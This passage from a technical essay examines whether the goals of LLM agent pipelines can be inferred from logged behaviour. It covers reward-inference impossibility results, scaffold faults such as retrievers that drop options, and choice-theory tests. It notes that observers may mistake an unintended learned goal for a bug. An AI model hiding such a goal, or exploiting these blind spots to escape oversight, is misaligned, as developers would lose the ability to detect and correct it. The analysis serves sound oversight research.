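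The size of c is a more serious difficulty. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so an explanation that is 10 bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. If the developer's pair were the shortest and the degenerate pairs were 200 bits longer, each degenerate pair would be 2^200 times less likely than the developer's under this prior, yet would still count as "amongst the pairs of lowest complexity" under Proposition 7 with c = 200. The reviewer who found the regret bound familiar also worried that the constant in an earlier draft could be large, and asked for an upper limit. The published paper specifies c only as "intuitively low enough".

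This objection is less effective against the problem of the flipped signs. Two minus signs add very little length to a description, and nothing guarantees that the true reward is the one without them. A reward for deleting mail may be shorter than a reward for keeping it just because the language has a built-in command for deletion, so the difference in length is not evidence about the agent.

### Other measures of simplicity

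Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which might seem to favor the degenerate pairs, because the greedy planner has to evaluate R_π for every available action and each evaluation runs the whole policy once. With 50 actions, it would run the pipeline 50 times to choose one command.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add either the running time or its logarithm to the combined length of the programs for p and R. Neither puts the indifferent planner at a disadvantage, because it ignores its input and runs the policy once. The greedy pair also avoids a disadvantage if its planner receives the reward's source code instead of the finished function. The planner can then check whether the code has the form "run π and compare", and if so, run π once and return its output. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, which requires planners that can read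 code.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has an extremely simple planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but the observer could then divide the states into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. For the email agent, that means a zero reward in s1 and R_π in s2.

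Armstrong also presents the argument in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Rohin Shah, who edited the series that reprinted the post, points out in a note that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every penalty that machine-learning engineers use to keep models simple. He still considers the proof suggestive.

One reader of the post proposed requiring a simple reward, a planner that is good at obtaining it, and a short running time, but then noticed that these requirements tend to select simple instrumental goals, such as maximizing entropy. For a pipeline that always works until it reaches its step limit, they might select a reward for using up steps.

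### Are sensible decompositions complex?

The proofs so far show only that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. To conclude that Occam's razor would mislead the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible decomposition to be considerably longer, which is their Conjecture 9. By "sensible" they mean compatible with human judgments about rationality. They can't define this formally, so their arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative.

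They first argue that human bias takes a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full decomposition would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Decomposing behavior into a planner and a reward also requires judgments that the behavior does not settle. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, in which participants disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If judgments about rationality vary this much, any decomposition includes information about the person who made it. People have also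 looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative but not a proof.

The first argument has a gap. The sensible decomposition can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behavior, if the behavior is complex too. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a billion bits long because it simulates that person's goals and biases. The sensible decomposition is then also about a billion bits long, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they contain the same program plus a wrapper.

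The argument from contingent judgments is a partial reply. A sensible decomposition determines both what the agent does and how far each action falls short of its reward. If these shortfalls can't be calculated easily from the shortest program for the agent's behavior, the decomposition needs extra bits. The NIPS reviewer first called the corresponding assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in the response to the review convincing. The assumption is still a conjecture, and nobody can check it by measuring the lengths of the shortest programs, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

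### The conjecture applied to a pipeline

The case for Conjecture 9 is weaker for a pipeline, because the developers have already written down part of the planner. A rule such as "when the history gets too long, replace it with a summary" takes a few lines of code. If we assume a reward, we can calculate the mistakes this rule causes by running the pipeline with and without it. We don't have to catalogue them one at a time, as psychologists do with human biases such as the effect of people's social security numbers on what they will pay for chocolate.

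The language model's weights take up far more space than the scaffold, and its biases are probably about as hard to describe as human biases.

Whether the conjecture holds then depends on which decomposition we consider sensible. A pipeline's program usually takes a prompt as input, but not a reward function. We could treat the prompt as a description of the reward and everything else as the planner. This pair is hardly longer than the program itself, so Conjecture 9 would be false for it. But the pair is simple because it assumes that the prompt describes the pipeline's reward, which is what we wanted to investigate. If we suspect that the model learned some other goal in training, we have to divide its weights into goals and limitations, and there is no short procedure for doing that.

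Even the short, readable code is not divided into planner and reward. Suppose the scaffold blocks every command that deletes files. We can count the block as part of the planner, in which case the agent may be trying to delete files and failing, or as part of the reward, in which case the agent avoids deletion because the reward penalizes it. The code is the same in both cases. Armstrong observes that complexity can move between planner and reward like this without increasing the total.

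He also describes an agent whose whole algorithm we know. It presses button B(0) until someone else presses button X, then switches to B(1), and switches again each time someone presses X. We can naturally assign it at least three rewards. The agent may value pressing B(0), in which case X overrides its preferences. It may value pressing B(1), in which case X frees it from a constraint. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. The same three interpretations apply if X is a configuration setting that switches a pipeline between two tools, and reading the code more carefully won't eliminate any of them.

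So simplicity may be more useful for pipelines than for people. If the sensible planner-reward pair is the shortest, a strict simplicity prior can rule out the pairs that merely wrap the policy. But it still gives no principled way to choose the sign of the reward or to decide whether a blocked command reflects the agent's goals or its limits.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, which needs explaining if nobody can infer a reward from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like, which humans did not learn from observation.

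A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a single observation is often enough, since someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself, clearly does not want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but leaves a huge number of other candidates. The example also convinces us only because we already assume that the person is reasonably good at getting what he wants.

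Agreement about a pipeline's motives is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Two engineers who read a log and conclude that the agent was trying to empty the inbox may agree because they share assumptions that work well for people. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that attributing preferences to satisfy them differs from attributing them to predict behavior. An engineer's success at predicting what a pipeline will do does not show that she has attributed the right goals to it.

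Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate one possible assumption with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but her opponent Bob is playing as if his is even stronger, and she calls. She may want to win the money and have estimated her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have estimated her chances from his confidence. They write a short algorithm for each version of Alice, and both algorithms make the call. We can tell from the code which Alice we have only if we assume that a variable labeled as her probability of winning really represents that.

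Another option is to assume that the planner stays the same across tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behavior alone is not enough to identify the reward, and proposes collecting behavior on tasks whose rewards are known, then learning to infer rewards from behavior. A third option is to treat apparent mistakes as good solutions to some earlier problem. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this idea for humans, whose biases might have been close to optimal in an ancestral environment, but object that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selected for. The equivalent assumption for a pipeline would be that its goal is a high score on whatever benchmark its developers used to tune it.

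Developers are likely to assume that the pipeline is trying to do what they designed it to do, and to attribute what they see as bugs to the planner. This assumption works well for fixing software, but it can't help them find out whether the model has learned an unintended goal, because they would classify the evidence for that goal as a bug.

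## Theory of structural errors: why methods built for noise go wrong

If a pipeline loses options before they reach the model, an observer who assumes noisy rationality can rank the options in the wrong order, and more data will only make the observer more confident in that ranking.

### A filter, a selector and an executor

We can write a pipeline's choice as three steps. A filter passes on a shortlist C of the available options, a selector picks an option b from the shortlist, and an executor turns b into the action a that appears in the log. The probability of a in state s is

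π(a | s) = Σ_C q(C | s) Σ_b σ(b | C) x(a | b, s)

where q is the probability that the filter passes on C, σ is the probability that the selector picks b from C, and x is the probability that the executor performs a after the selector has picked b.

If the selector is noisily rational, σ is a softmax over the shortlist, whereas the standard likelihood in IRL is a softmax over all the options. That likelihood then equals π only if the filter passes every option to the selector and the executor always performs what the selector picked. When the executor is reliable, the likelihood leaves out only the filter.

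Suppose three options have true values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. The filter is a retriever that passes two of the three to the selector. It drops A in 80% of cases, perhaps because A's description shares few words with the search query, and drops B and C in 10% of cases each. The selector is a softmax with β = 1.

| Option dropped | How often | Selector picks A | Selector picks B | Selector picks C |
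|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| B | 10% | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 |
| C | 10% | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Overall share | | 0.1612 | 0.6117 | 0.2271 |

An observer who fits a softmax with β = 1 to all three options estimates the difference in value between two options as the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. For A minus B, the estimate is log(0.1612/0.6117) ≈ −1.33, when the true difference is +1. The observer places B 0.99 above C, close to the true difference of 1, but places A 0.34 below C when it is truly 2 above. The observer therefore ranks B first, C second and A last.

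The standard error of the estimate for A minus B after n choices is approximately

√(1/(0.1612n) + 1/(0.6117n)) ≈ 2.80/√n

With 1,000 choices, the standard error is 0.089 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.51 to −1.16. With 100,000 choices, the standard error is 0.0089 and the interval runs from −1.35 to −1.32. The true value is 26 standard errors from the estimate in the smaller sample and about 264 in the larger one.

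The softmax reproduces the three shares exactly, because shares that add up to 1 contain two free numbers and the softmax has two free differences in value. An observer therefore can't tell from the choices alone that the model is missing anything. With a log of the shortlists, the observer could include the filter in the likelihood and recover the true values.

A better selector doesn't help much either. If all three values were ten times larger, a noisily rational agent that saw every option would almost always pick A. But this pipeline would pick A about 20% of the time and B about 80%, because the retriever would still leave out A in four cases out of five.

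### The same rate of random choice

By contrast, another pipeline always shows the selector all three options but, in 80% of cases, ignores the selector and chooses uniformly at random. The softmax alone would give shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Mixing in the random choices changes them to 0.400, 0.316 and 0.285.

The same observer now puts A 0.24 above B, and B 0.10 above C. Both differences are far too small, but the order is right. Random choice adds the same amount, about 0.267, to every option's share, so it can't change their order. The retriever instead shifts choices from A to B and C.

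The retriever makes the agent look as if it has a different preference, whereas uniform noise would make it look more indifferent than it is. The usual picture of a noisy agent is therefore misleading about how "80% errors" will affect an inference.

### When a wrong planner still gives the right reward

Skalse and Abate define exactly what it means for an assumption about the planner to tolerate an error. Let f be the planner that the observer assumes and g the planner that actually produced the behavior. The observer sees the policy g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward, and infers some R₁ for which f(R₁) is the same policy. The assumption f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

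1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
3. Rewards that give the same policy under f are themselves equivalent.
4. f and g are different planners.

The third condition rules out cases in which g happens to avoid the rewards that f does not distinguish. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way.

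Skalse and Abate prove that, under the weaker meaning, noisy rationality is robust to g if and only if g always gives every action a positive probability and gives the highest probability to all the optimal actions and no others. The actual planner doesn't have to resemble a softmax in any other way.

Uniform random choice meets this condition, whatever the true reward is. The retriever fails it because A is the best option but the least frequent. Even a retriever with a mild bias against A would fail, because the condition must hold for every possible reward. If A were only slightly better than B, a slightly higher chance of dropping A would be enough to make B more frequent.

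If we also want the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, noisy rationality is robust only to a wrong value of β. Uniform random choice fails this stricter test. For example, under the true reward, always choosing B is worth 1, while choosing A 45% of the time and C otherwise is worth 0.9. Under the reward inferred from the noisy pipeline, with C set to zero, these policies are worth about 0.10 and 0.15, so the observer wrongly prefers the second. This matters if someone wants to use the reward to make trade-offs, not just to find the best option.

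The other standard assumptions about the planner are no more robust. An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy (MCE) can get the weight α on the entropy bonus wrong and still rank policies correctly, but any other error can make the ranking wrong. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, any error at all can do so. Even mistaking an MCE agent for a noisily rational one can lead the observer to infer the wrong optimal action, because an MCE agent may take a worse action more often than a better one.

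The requirement of positive probability may be a problem for pipelines, because their code often makes an action impossible. Skalse and Abate think the requirement can often be dropped, since most sensible algorithms would treat such an action as very unlikely. Dropping it helps only when the impossible action is a bad one, because if the scaffold always blocks the best action, that action still isn't the most frequent.

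### Small errors in the assumed planner

A rare scaffold fault may do little damage. If the pipeline normally showed all three options and lost A in 1% of cases, the observer would estimate A's reward as 0.97 above B's instead of 1.

Skalse and Abate nevertheless prove that no general guarantee of this kind exists. A planner g is a δ-perturbation of the assumed planner f if their policies never differ by more than δ for any reward. Assuming f tolerates all such perturbations only if rewards that are far apart always lead f to policies that are more than δ apart. No continuous planner has this property when the distance between rewards is measured by how differently they rank policies.

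A tiny reward and its opposite both lead to nearly random behavior. Suppose an agent values A at 0.01 and B at 0. With β = 1, it picks A 50.25% of the time, and with the values swapped, it picks A 49.75% of the time. So a fault that shifts half a percentage point of choices can reverse the inferred preference. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, their proof shows this problem only near the zero reward, and an observer could avoid it by assuming that the agent cares at least a minimum amount about the outcome.

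Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They show that an adversary could make the inferred reward badly wrong with a planner arbitrarily close to the assumed one, by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the observer happens to see. But they consider this unlikely in practice and look for conditions that rule it out.

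Their main theorem concerns a reward with parameters θ that the observer estimates by maximum likelihood. It bounds the expected squared error in θ by

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the true and the assumed policy

The KL divergence is the average gap, over the states the agent visits, between the log probabilities that the two policies give to the agent's actual choices. The constant c is the minimum curvature of each action's log probability as θ changes. The theorem requires this minimum to hold for both policies, a condition called strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues explain it roughly as requiring that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla.

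They also tested the relation in three gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game. In one version, they trained a policy to imitate ten human players and moved the assumed planner toward it step by step. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed planner became more accurate.

This is good evidence that better models of the planner usually help. But the theorem limits only the size of the error, and for a pipeline its direction matters. A pipeline whose retriever drops A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each, has a KL divergence of 0.14 from the softmax over all three options. The pipeline with 80% random choices has a larger divergence, 0.20, but the observer still ranks A first. With the retriever, the observer ranks B first.

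Hong and colleagues weight each state by how often the agent visits it, so a fault confined to one rare state adds little to the average divergence, even if the scaffold changes the agent's choice every time in that state. A low average is therefore little reassurance if the rare state is the one with the large, important inbox.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

An observer may also assume the right kind of planner but the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Hong and colleagues find that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to either error. Skalse and Abate find that even the smallest error can make the distance between the inferred and true rewards at least 0.5, or arbitrarily close to it, on their scale from 0 to 1.

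Skalse and Abate's result follows from the same ambiguity that keeps an inferred reward from transferring to a new environment. Two rewards that lead to the same behavior under the true dynamics can be at or near distance 1 under the observer's slightly different dynamics. The observer infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them. If we compare rewards under the true dynamics instead, the observer's set of candidates contains two rewards that are this far apart.

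The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity. They also measure error as the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object to this measure because two opposite rewards can be close together if both are small. However, their own worst cases include the rewards with huge offsetting terms that a sensible observer would avoid.

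Hong and colleagues' bound can also be too loose to be useful. With three actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it limits the KL divergence to 5.5. An agent that chose entirely at random among A, B and C would have a divergence of only 0.31 from the softmax.

Some scaffold faults do amount to wrong dynamics. If the executor silently blocks a command, the effect differs from what the observer expects, and perhaps from what the model predicts. Suppose the selector sees all three options, but the executor fails on A 80% of the time and performs B as a fallback. If the observer's log contains only the final actions, A appears 13% of the time and B 78%, so the observer infers a reward for A that is 1.76 lower than B's. If the log also contains the selector's picks, the observer can correct the transition probabilities and remove this error.

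Other faults resemble a wrong discount factor. A worker call that is given only its own subtask will ignore how its answer affects later steps. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated agent that looks at most four steps ahead, so it goes to a nearby reward and misses one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the agent hurt the inference far more than the agent's irrationality did.

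The retriever's fault belongs to neither group, because the selector may plan perfectly and have an exact model of what each action does and still never be given A. Of the results so far, only the general condition on the most frequent action applies directly to this fault. Skalse and Abate leave agents with partial information, environments with memory and multi-agent environments to later work, and a pipeline can involve all three.

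### Wrong assumptions about the available options

The closest published analogue of a dropped option is in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021). The paper studies a robot that learns from a person's choices but is wrong about which options she was choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. The robot assumes that she also considered the cheaper pack with more peanuts, and infers that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting less.

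Their robot uses the softmax likelihood but sums over the options it assumes the person has, while the person chooses from a different set. To measure the effect of this mismatch, they placed a simulated person and robot in four gridworlds with a goal and patches of lava. The person gave the best demonstration from a limited set, and the robot inferred how much the person cared about avoiding lava and finishing quickly. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options, so it is negative when the wrong assumption happens to lead to more reward.

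| Assumed options compared with real options | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options added | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the options didn't change what the robot did. The averages come from only 24 cases per row, and Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the option sets at random. They note that real people's options don't arise this way. Scaffolds don't drop options this way either.

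An observer of our retriever always assumes the pipeline had one more option than it did. When the retriever drops B or C, the pipeline can still choose A, the best option, and the observer's mistake is mild. When it drops A, which happens 80% of the time, the fourth row applies.

Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect that it has assumed the wrong set of options for a person if the person does something the robot thought impossible. This never happens when a pipeline drops an option, because everything the pipeline does is on the observer's list of options.

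They also found that robots that assumed extra options tended to be less confident than they should have been. This is consistent with the growing confidence in the retriever example, because their robots learned from one demonstration in each case, while the observer sees the retriever repeat the same fault thousands of times and counts each repetition as fresh evidence.

The last row contains the worst failures, with a regret of up to 24.7. For example, a pipeline might have only a mediocre patch and a broken one to choose from, and pick the mediocre one. If the observer doesn't know about the broken patch and assumes that the alternatives were all better, the pipeline seems to have picked the worst option on purpose, and the observer infers the opposite of its true reward. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this case rarer.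 This advice has a drawback for pipelines, since a longer list also contains more options that the scaffold may have dropped.

An observer's mistakes about which options a person had provably cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from the real set of options as from the set the observer assumes, and each pair of real and assumed sets must be as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. Observers of pipelines can't rely on the second condition, because scaffolds usually shorten the list of options and observers usually assume the full one.

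### When a structural error is harmless

An observer infers the difference between two options exactly right if the filter always keeps or drops them together. In every shortlist that contains both, the softmax gives them the correct odds, and the other shortlists contain neither. For example, if the retriever dropped only C, the observer would still find A exactly 1 above B and would only undervalue C.

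The order also stays the same if the filter drops all options equally often. If each option is missing a third of the time, the observer would put A 0.48 above B and B 0.95 above C.

A biased filter can still leave the best option as the most frequent choice if the bias is small compared with the differences in value. In our example, with B and C sharing the remaining cases equally, A falls behind B when the retriever drops it about 48% of the time, and behind C at about 74%. The observer can't calculate these thresholds without already knowing the true values, which the inference was supposed to find.

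A structural error does no harm if we only want to predict the same pipeline under the same conditions. The fitted softmax reproduces the retriever's effect perfectly. But once an engineer repairs the retriever so that it passes on all three options, the fitted values still predict that the pipeline will choose A 16% of the time, when the true figure will be 67%. If someone instead gives the fitted reward to a perfect planner, the planner will always choose B and earn 1 per choice, which is half of what it could earn and hardly more than the 0.93 that the faulty pipeline already earns.

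### Assuming only a limit on how badly the agent does

An observer can also stop modeling the agent's mistakes as noise. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to frequent actions even when they are not the best. They prove that a standard noise-based estimator can keep an error of constant size on data from which their method recovers the reward almost perfectly.

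In their method, the observer declares only how far each agent may fall short of the best possible result, and keeps every reward consistent with this limit. How the agent falls short doesn't matter, so the method allows both dropped options and random slips. With several agents, the observer keeps the rewards consistent with all the limits.

For the retriever example, we can scale the rewards as Kim and colleagues do, so that none is negative and they add up to 1. The true reward is then 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 0 for C, and the pipeline falls short of the best result by about 0.36. An observer who allows a shortfall of 0.4 keeps the true reward as a possibility, but also keeps a reward of 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, so the data no longer determine which option is best.

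This answer is less precise than the softmax's, but it doesn't exclude the true reward. The declared limit is still a normative assumption, and developers who trust their pipeline may set it too low. If they allow a shortfall of only 0.2, they exclude the true reward and keep the one that ranks B first and A last.

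## Choice theory of multi-stage procedures: whether one objective fits at all

In the retriever example, the selector had a true ranking of the options, but the observer inferred the wrong one. For some pipelines, no single ranking fits all their choices. Economists worked out when this happens by studying people who choose in stages.

Choice theorists use data on an agent's choices from different menus, where a menu is the set of options available on one occasion. The standard test is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which requires that if the agent picks x when y is available, it never picks y when x is available. An agent that picks one option from every menu satisfies WARP exactly when it always picks the available option that is highest in some fixed ranking.

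### A cycle from two sensible criteria

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study an agent who applies the same two criteria, in the same order, to every menu. The first eliminates every option that another available option beats, and the second picks from what remains. Each criterion compares options in pairs and may leave some pairs unranked.

Their example is a commuter who compares routes first by traffic and then by length. A coding pipeline can choose between patches in the same way. It can first drop any patch if another one passes all the same tests and at least one more, and then submit the shortest patch left.

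| Patch | Tests passed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 lines |
| Y | 2 and 3 | 20 lines |
| Z | 2 | 5 lines |

Given X and Y, the pipeline keeps both, since each passes a test that the other fails, and submits X because it is shorter. Given Y and Z, it drops Z and submits Y. Given X and Z, it keeps both and submits Z. So it picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. These choices form a cycle, although neither criterion contains one, so no single ranking fits them.

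Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially rationalizable choice with transitive rationales*, find that cycles can occur even when the first criterion is transitive and the second is a standard preference, as both are here. In an experiment cited by Manzini and Mariotti, 64% of subjects chose in a cycle at least once among three options.

Noisy rationality can't explain the cycle either. If a pipeline picks X over Y 90% of the time and Y over Z 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 in each case. A softmax with one value per patch then implies odds of 81 to 1 for X over Z, so it can't fit a pipeline that usually picks Z over X.

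### What a fixed sequence of criteria cannot produce

Manzini and Mariotti prove that an agent's choices could have come from two criteria of this kind exactly when they satisfy two conditions:

- Expansion: if the agent picks x from each of two menus, it also picks x from the two menus combined.
- Weak WARP: if the agent picks x over y when nothing else is available, and also picks x from some larger menu that includes y, it never picks y from a menu in between that includes x.

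For example, suppose someone picks steak when the menu has only steak and fish, and also when it adds a long list of pizzas. They should not switch to fish when the menu adds only a few of those pizzas.

An agent with more criteria can produce more patterns of choice, but however many it uses, an option that wins every pairwise comparison must also win when all the options are available. For each rival, the first criterion that separates the two ranks the winner higher and eliminates the rival, so a later criterion that favors the rival cannot change the result.

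A retriever with two slots breaks this rule. Suppose it goes down the list B, C, A and passes the first two available options to a selector that prefers A to B and B to C. The pipeline chooses A over B and A over C, because any pair fits into the two slots. When all three are available, the retriever passes B and C, and the selector picks B. No sequence of pairwise criteria reproduces this pipeline, because the retriever counts options instead of comparing them.

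Manzini and Mariotti also prove that every violation of WARP includes a pairwise cycle or an option that is chosen in every pairwise comparison but not from a larger menu. An engineer checking whether a single ranking fits therefore needs to look for only these two patterns.

Finding an inconsistency in an agent's choices does not show that the agent has no goal. Manzini and Mariotti mention a polite guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. From three pieces he takes the middle one, but he takes the smallest when choosing between it and either of the others. A purchasing pipeline told to buy good equipment but never the most expensive model would choose in the same way, with no fault in its code.

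These results assume that the agent always makes the same choice from the same menu and applies the criteria in a fixed order. Manzini and Mariotti did not know which choices an agent could produce by varying the order, as a pipeline might if a planning call decides which check to run first. The two conditions are also stated for choices from every possible menu. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, so a real log will cover only some of them. For this case, Manzini and Mariotti give a combined condition that works on any collection of menus.

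### Inferring a preference through a filter

If we know that a filter stands in front of the selector, we can ask what the choices reveal about the selector's ranking. Without any restriction on the filter they reveal nothing, because the filter may have passed only the option that the agent picked. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, add one restriction. Let Γ(S) be the options from menu S that the agent considers, and let S \ x be the same menu without x. They call Γ an attention filter if

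Γ(S) = Γ(S \ x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

In a pipeline, this means that deleting an option that was not on the shortlist does not change the shortlist. A search tool that returns the first N results satisfies this condition.

The restriction lets us infer some preferences from choices. Suppose the agent picks x from a menu, and picks something else after we remove another option, y. Its shortlist must have changed, since the same shortlist would have led to the same pick. An attention filter's shortlist changes only if y was on it. The agent therefore considered y and still picked x, so it prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the choices reveal only these preferences and those that follow from them by transitivity.

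Ordinary revealed preference gives contradictory preferences for the two-slot retriever. The pipeline picks B when A, B and C are all available, which should mean that it prefers B to A, but picks A when only A and B are available, which should mean that it prefers A to B. The new rule avoids this contradiction. Removing C from the full menu changes the pick from B to A, so the selector prefers B to C. Removing A does not change the pick, and no other removal reveals a preference.

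This leaves the position of A unknown. The same choices would fit a selector that ranks A last, if the retriever hid the other option whenever A appeared in a pair. To recover the full ranking of A over B over C, we also need to know that the selector always sees at least two options, so that it compares both options in every pair. Masatlioglu and colleagues call this result trivial, but it is useful for pipelines because the number of slots is often a setting a developer can look up.

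We can also use the ranking to locate the fault. The selector prefers A to B, and the pipeline picked B when A was on the menu, so A cannot have reached the selector. We can infer this without a log of the shortlists if we can vary the menu. The observer who fitted a softmax to the earlier retriever could not do this because they had choices from only one menu.

Knowing the filter can reverse a conclusion that seems safe. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed that y is better for someone than x if she sometimes picks y when x is available and never picks x when y is. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. The store always puts y and z there if it has them, and replaces y with x when y sells out. With everything in stock, she buys z. Once y is gone she buys x, and once z is gone too she buys a fourth product,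 t. By the removal rule, she prefers z to y and x to z, and therefore x to y, although she never buys x while the store has y. Two files too long to fit together in a model's context could produce the same pattern.

The method reveals nothing about an agent whose choices all satisfy WARP, because removing an option that such an agent did not pick never changes its choice. The agent may be following a consistent ranking, or its scaffold may be forwarding a single option each time.

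### Scaffold faults that mislead the rule

Suppose each option's description takes up 40,000 tokens and the model's context holds 100,000. Two descriptions fit but three do not, and when given three, the scaffold keeps only the last one, C. The selector again prefers A to B and B to C.

| Menu | Two-slot retriever passes | Pick | Overflowing scaffold passes | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C | B | C | C |
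| A, B | A, B | A | A, B | A |
| A, C | A, C | A | A, C | A |
| B, C | B, C | B | B, C | B |

The overflowing scaffold does not have an attention filter, because deleting A makes room for B even though the scaffold already drops A from the full menu. Removing A changes the pick from C to B, and removing B changes it to A. If we applied the rule anyway, we would conclude that the selector ranks C highest, although it ranks C lowest.

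Masatlioglu and colleagues discuss this same pattern of choices. They suggest an agent who searches harder when the decision is difficult, and so finds the excellent option C only when A and B are both present. The choices fit this explanation as well as they fit a full context window. If we assumed that the selector always sees at least two options, we would find a contradiction, because the choices from pairs would rank C last and C could then never be chosen from all three.

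Several other common designs violate the condition:

- A retriever that passes every option of at least average relevance. With scores of 9, 5 and 1, the average is 5 and the first two pass. Delete the third, which had not passed, and the average rises to 7, so the second option fails too.
- A model that compares options in pairs and drops every loser, if its comparisons are not transitive. If P knocks out Q, and Q knocks out R, but P does not knock out R, then deleting Q saves R.
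- A planning call that reads the whole list and decides from it how many options are worth opening. Masatlioglu and colleagues make an exception for menus that themselves convey information of this kind.

If retrieval is random, the pick may change for reasons unrelated to the option we removed. We would have to run the pipeline on both menus many times, and the theory for a fixed shortlist would not directly apply to the resulting frequencies.

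Choices can refute the model. If the rule reveals that the agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, the agent is not maximizing any ranking through an attention filter. But the overflowing scaffold produces no such cycle, so the absence of a cycle does not show that the filter meets the condition.

### No objective, or too many

No reward function that assigns one number to each patch makes the patch pipeline's cycle optimal. If the reward may also depend on the menu, a suitable reward function always exists, because the greedy decomposition works when the state includes the menu.

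Three comparisons are enough to refute every reward that depends only on the patch, if the pipeline makes them reliably. No comparison could refute the reward that depends on the menu, but it also gives no prediction for a menu that we have not tried. Saying that a pipeline "has an objective" is therefore informative only if we also say what the objective does not depend on.

Once we allow for a filter, more than one ranking fits the choices. The test check is an attention filter, as any transitive first criterion is, and Masatlioglu and colleagues give two explanations for a cycle like this one. The agent may rank Z over X over Y and overlook Z whenever Y is available, or it may rank X over Y over Z and overlook X when Z is the only alternative. We can be certain that X ranks above Y, since both rankings agree on that, but Z is the best patch in one and the worst in the other. The first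 ranking matches the code, where shorter patches win.

Choices do not uniquely determine the criteria of a shortlist method either. Manzini and Mariotti show how to construct a pair of criteria from the choices. For the patches, their construction produces a first criterion that ranks X over Y and Y over Z, and a second criterion that is the cycle itself. The real test check does not rank X against Y, but both pairs of criteria reproduce every choice.

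Even the correct explanation can mislead someone who treats the filter as a defect. If a developer "repaired" the patch pipeline so that the last stage saw every patch, it would always choose Z, the shortest, which fails a test that Y passes. The developer presumably wants something that the test checks for. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that attention may partly reflect preference, and that someone judging the agent's welfare would then need to know more concretely how the shortlist was formed. Treating a stage as a goal or as a limitation is again a normative assumption.

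### Components with objectives of their own

A pipeline may also contain several components, each with its own objective. A coder's objective might be to finish, and a reviewer's to keep bugs few. Economists have long faced this problem with households and firms. *New Developments in Aggregation Economics* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2011) surveys when a group's purchases look like those of a single consumer and when an observer can recover the members' preferences from them.

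The oldest result, from 1886, concerns a group whose members each spend their own share of its income. The group's total purchases are independent of how the income is divided only if every member would spend an extra dollar the same way, regardless of how much they already have. Suppose two workers share a token budget, and one spends 80% of any extra tokens on searching while the other spends 20%. Moving 1,000 tokens from the second to the first adds 600 tokens of searching. The pipeline then seems to value searching more, although neither worker's preferences have changed.

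An objective fitted to the whole group can also be a poor guide to its members' welfare. Chiappori and Ekeland cite examples in which a reform raises the utility of the fitted "representative consumer" but makes every actual person worse off.

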